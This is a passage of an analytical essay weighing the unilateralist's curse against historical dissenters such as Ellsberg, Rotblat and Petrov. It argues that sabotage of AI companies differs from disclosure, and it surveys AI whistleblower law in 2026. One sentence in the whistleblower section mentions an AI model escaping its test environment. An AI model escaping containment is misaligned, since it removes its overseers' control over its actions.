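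The two governments that matter most were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Each country can point to the other as a reason not to slow down, much as the developers Tan describes do.

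Since October there has been some progress on checking what companies do, but much less on binding them. In his November essay, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. He also welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help after an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

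The legislation Amodei proposes would bind American companies that haven't volunteered. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This liability resembles Tan's private penalty, except that a court can award damages only after the harm.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as an objection to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. A saboteur who damages an American company can't bring about such a pause. At best, one developer stops for a while, and its competitors in the United States and China carry on.

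## Whistleblowers, dissenters and lone acts that turned out well

A rule against acting alone would have restrained some people whom many now admire. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity. They accept that, judging by history, it is far from clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it. Mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress, despite hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them. A would-be saboteur can take some encouragement from this, since other people's disapproval doesn't prove that an act is wrong.

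### Ellsberg and Rotblat

Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, had worked on a secret government history of the Vietnam War, now known as the Pentagon Papers. It showed how hopeless the American military position was. Ellsberg tried to persuade members of Congress to release it, and when that failed, he gave it to the *New York Times* in 1971. The government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing it, but the Supreme Court refused. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

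Other people had clearance to read the Pentagon Papers and could have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of these people didn't think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret. The imaginary vote that rules out arson would therefore also have ruled out one of the best-known leaks in American history.

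Nobody held such a vote, though, and some of Ellsberg's colleagues may have kept quiet because they feared prison or the end of their careers. If so, their silence was poor evidence about the value of a leak.

Rotblat's case is harder to judge a success or a failure, because his disclosure set off Britain's bomb project in response to a German threat that he later thought he had overestimated. His resignation from the Manhattan Project was also a lone decision, but it left every other physicist free to stay. An employee who resigns from an AI company because of the danger is in much the same position. If the employee has overestimated the danger, the company loses one person's labour and can hire somebody else, so the unilateralist's curse gives almost no reason to avoid this kind of dissent.

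### The argument that the curse is mostly good

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, makes much more of the historical objection than Bostrom and colleagues do. He names four people who did great good by acting alone:

- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.
- Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist who saved about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis.
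- Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who made his colleagues disinfect their hands decades before most of the profession accepted the practice.
- Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in the United States and went back to lead others out.

Hornbein argues that many things already discourage people from acting alone. People conform by reflex, are loyal to their friends, and risk punishments ranging from lost funding to execution if they dissent. Better ways of doing things are also hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles and slow progress. He thinks the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the harms in most areas, and that anyone who opposes a particular act should point to its specific harms instead of appealing to the curse.

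His examples show that lone acts can do enormous good, but he chose them because they did, so they don't show how often such acts succeed. The people in them also had less to predict than someone attacking an AI company would. Tubman and Schindler could see whom they were saving, and Semmelweis could count the deaths on his wards. Petrov declined to set off a drastic response, which is nearly the opposite of taking a drastic step. The benefit of sabotaging an AI company depends on how competitors, voters and governments respond over several years.

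Tubman and Schindler show that breaking the law can be right. But the people who would have stopped them were slaveholders and Nazis, whose values were the main problem, so their objections were not independent estimates of the common good.

Hornbein makes a partial exception for fields that need particular caution, such as weapons technology. He says people already understand the dangers there, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. So even his defence of unilateral action doesn't extend easily to violence. His request for specific harms is reasonable, and step 6 of the argument against sabotage tries to meet it.

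The readers who replied to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* found problems on both sides of the argument. One pointed out that 90% of a population may have taken their opinion from the same guru, while the other 10%, who belong to many different faiths, all think he is wrong. The reader compared this with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. When forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same conclusion, Tetlock treats their agreement as stronger evidence than any of their individual forecasts.

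This is a good reason not to simply count how many people agree. But it helps a would-be saboteur only if people with very different backgrounds have independently concluded that an attack would do good. The reader's own advice was "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

Another reader thought the curse could be mostly good and then suddenly become harmful. The reader argued that whoever invented the machine gun only brought it forward slightly, because somebody else would have invented it soon afterwards, but that a future invention might end human history. The reply was that every age could have said something similar, and that fear of the unknown has accompanied most innovations. Both points could be true of AI. If the danger is new, past experience is a poor guide to whether lone acts will turn out well, including those against AI companies.

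A third reader argued that the model doesn't fit Ellsberg, because most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. On this view, they weren't judging the common good, so their refusals deserved little weight.

Violence came up only briefly. One participant wondered what older technology had let a single person change the world, and could think only of weapons used for assassination. In every case they recalled, they would have preferred the victim to live. This is only one person's recollection, but nobody else in the discussion named an assassination that turned out well, though they gave many examples of people who did good by acting alone.

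### Four replies to the objection

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful lone acts may be more memorable than failures because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Suppose 90 out of 100 lone acts each did 1 unit of harm, and the other ten each did 5 units of good. Together they did 40 units more harm than good. A historian who recorded only acts that did at least 2 units of good or harm would list ten successes and no failures.

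But if each success had been worth +10, the hundred acts would have had a net value of +10. The reply is a reason to distrust lists of heroes, but it doesn't settle whether unilateral action has been good or bad on balance. Some failures are also memorable, such as Austin's rabbits.

Their next reply concerns who should have a vote. People outside the government might have supported Ellsberg's leak even if those with clearance did not, but outsiders couldn't judge documents they hadn't read. In an earlier version of the argument, from 2013, they proposed getting around this by imagining that outsiders already knew the secret and asking whether those outsiders would want it released.

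There was a good reason to include the public in Ellsberg's case, since the war was being fought in its name and at its expense, though the reply can look like choosing whom to count in order to get the right answer. The 2013 version also warned that deference could strengthen groups that are already too powerful. If any boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by withdrawing, people outside it are better off when the bosses don't defer to one another. An AI company's staff could be in a similar position if their employer were hiding a danger. The cartel example supports leaving or speaking out in that case, but not an outsider setting fire to the building.

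The third reply is that the curse may have helped by offsetting excessive caution. To see how this could work in the model, suppose that acts worth +1 and −1 are equally common, that five people could carry out each one, and that each person acts only if their estimate of the act's value exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold represents more fear or deference.

| Estimate needed before a person acts | Act worth +1 happens | Act worth −1 happens | Average effect |
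|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | over 99.9% | 57.8% | +0.21 |
| Above 1 | 96.9% | 10.9% | +0.43 |
| Above 2 | 57.8% | 0.7% | +0.29 |
| Above 3 | 10.9% | 0.02% | +0.05 |

A moderate reluctance to act improves on naive judgment, but people in the bottom row are so reluctant that they miss nearly every good act. If a hundred of them could act, the average effect would rise to +0.45, because only one has to be convinced enough to carry out a good act and hardly any would carry out a bad one.

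This reply is persuasive about the past, but it weakens the principle of conformity wherever people are still too timid. Bostrom and colleagues think science may have lost most of its bias against independent thought since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality. Hornbein thinks people will always face pressure to conform. Both could be right about different groups, since a company's employees may be too afraid to report a danger, while someone planning an attack may not be cautious enough.

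The fourth reply, which appears only in the 2013 version, is that humanity may have been lucky. An irrationally confident gambler sometimes wins. Over many centuries the luck should run out, unless the bets were correlated. For example, someone who makes 100 independent bets for equal stakes, each with a 40% chance of winning, has less than a 2% chance of finishing ahead. If all the bets win or lose together, the chance is 40%. People who defied authority may in effect have all been making one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well.

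Past mavericks may have been lucky, but that would be hard to test with only one history to examine, and luck could explain away almost any evidence against the principle. This explanation also has different practical consequences from the reply about excessive caution. If luck explains the good outcomes, people should become more willing to defer, but more deference could make things worse if the mavericks were offsetting a timidity that still exists.

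### Whether the objection covers sabotage

Most of the famous dissenters offered ideas or information that other people could reject. A reader of Hornbein's post made this point about books, which have no effect until many people choose to read and act on them.

The curse is much weaker when others can reject bad ideas. Suppose again that initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, but that others recognise each bad idea and drop it after a tenth of the harm. Five naive people then add an average of 0.47 instead of 0.21, and a very large group adds 0.45 instead of nothing. A society with this protection can tolerate many people with mostly bad ideas, because it keeps the few good ones and loses little on the rest. An attack lacks this protection because it injures people or destroys property before anyone can reject it.

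A disclosure can also improve other people's decisions. Ellsberg gave voters and members of Congress evidence about the war, and they still had to decide what to do about it. His leak took away the government's choice to keep the papers secret, but it didn't end the war by itself. An arsonist may draw attention to AI, but a fire provides no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The arsonist is trying to decide by force what a company will be able to build.

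A mistaken disclosure can be easy or impossible to correct, depending on who receives it. A regulator can investigate a report, find nothing wrong and close the file. A false accusation in a newspaper does more damage, though the company can answer it. A real secret can't be made secret again once it has been published. The harm from attacks varies as widely, but an attacker has much less control over it than a whistleblower has over the harm from a disclosure.

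The harm usually falls on different people too. A whistleblower often loses a job or faces prosecution, whereas an attacker endangers guards, employees and neighbours. The attacker may also go to prison, which some may see as proof of integrity. Accepting punishment shows sincerity, but sincere people can still cause harm, and Austin was presumably sincere when he released his rabbits. Leaks can also hurt others, since a document can expose an informant or ruin an innocent colleague.

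Finally, a person with information can often take it to someone with legal authority to act, as Ellsberg tried to do. That official can check the evidence and may know things the whistleblower doesn't. No official can lawfully approve arson, so a would-be attacker who wants to use a proper channel has to propose something lawful instead.

### When disclosure is itself dangerous

Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced together the mechanism and published it. They believed secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the weapon, but thought the benefits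 were greater.

This is close to a pure unilateralist situation. One magazine published what four governments had kept secret, and it couldn't withdraw the information afterwards. Each government gained from keeping the secret, so their silence was weaker evidence against publishing than four independent refusals would normally be. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. The case counts against Hornbein's claim that altruists are a minor factor in weapons technology.

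Biologists had a similar dispute over horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its method for assembling the virus from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. The researchers hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared it would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. Defenders replied that specialists already knew this was possible, because another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

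That defence is reasonable when applied to the fact that such a synthesis could work, but weaker when applied to the practical details, which can save an imitator time and failed attempts. The vaccine might have justified the experiment without justifying full publication, but one laboratory and one journal were enough to make that decision for everyone.

An AI employee could face the same choice after discovering, for example, that a model can help someone make a weapon. The public may need to know that the danger exists, and an official may need to see the proof, but hardly anyone needs the instructions. Publishing the instructions would be more like sabotage than like Ellsberg's leak, because strangers would bear the harm and nobody could undo it.

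### Channels for AI employees in 2026

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal.

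Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government body that a model could escape from its test environment, before one did. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee from retaliation.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

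In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but find several weaknesses. It covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. It protects people who report violations of federal law but not of state AI laws, which are developing faster. It may also leave out researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models but are not on its payroll.

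Money and contracts can also keep people quiet. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but it wouldn't stop the company from imposing the agreement. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may obey it anyway. American financial regulators already treat imposing such an agreement as a violation, and Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They also want the bill to mention shares explicitly, because AI employees often receive much of their pay in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale.

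Congress hasn't passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which is a spoiler case because any one senator can block it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill's prospects were uncertain later that month. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

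California already has a narrower law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law mainly covers employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who foresaw an accident that would injure twenty people might have no protection under this law.

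Federal legislation could weaken state protections for AI whistleblowers. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft bill from two House members that would protect whistleblowers but override state laws on model development for three years. In an earlier dispute over such plans, a coalition argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state laws would remove critical whistleblower protections, including the safety standards themselves, without which an employee has no violation to report.

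In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool where people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover these reports from August 2026. The tool may not help with a danger that the Act doesn't address. Someone who works for an American company in California may still depend on American law if the company dismisses them.

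None of this guarantees that anyone will act on a report. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. The curse gives a reason to treat these exceptions differently, because an employee who has reported a danger and received no adequate answer has at least given somebody else a chance to find a mistake, while one who decides in advance that reporting would be futile is again relying on private judgment. If the danger is only days away, though, there may be no time for anything but private judgment.
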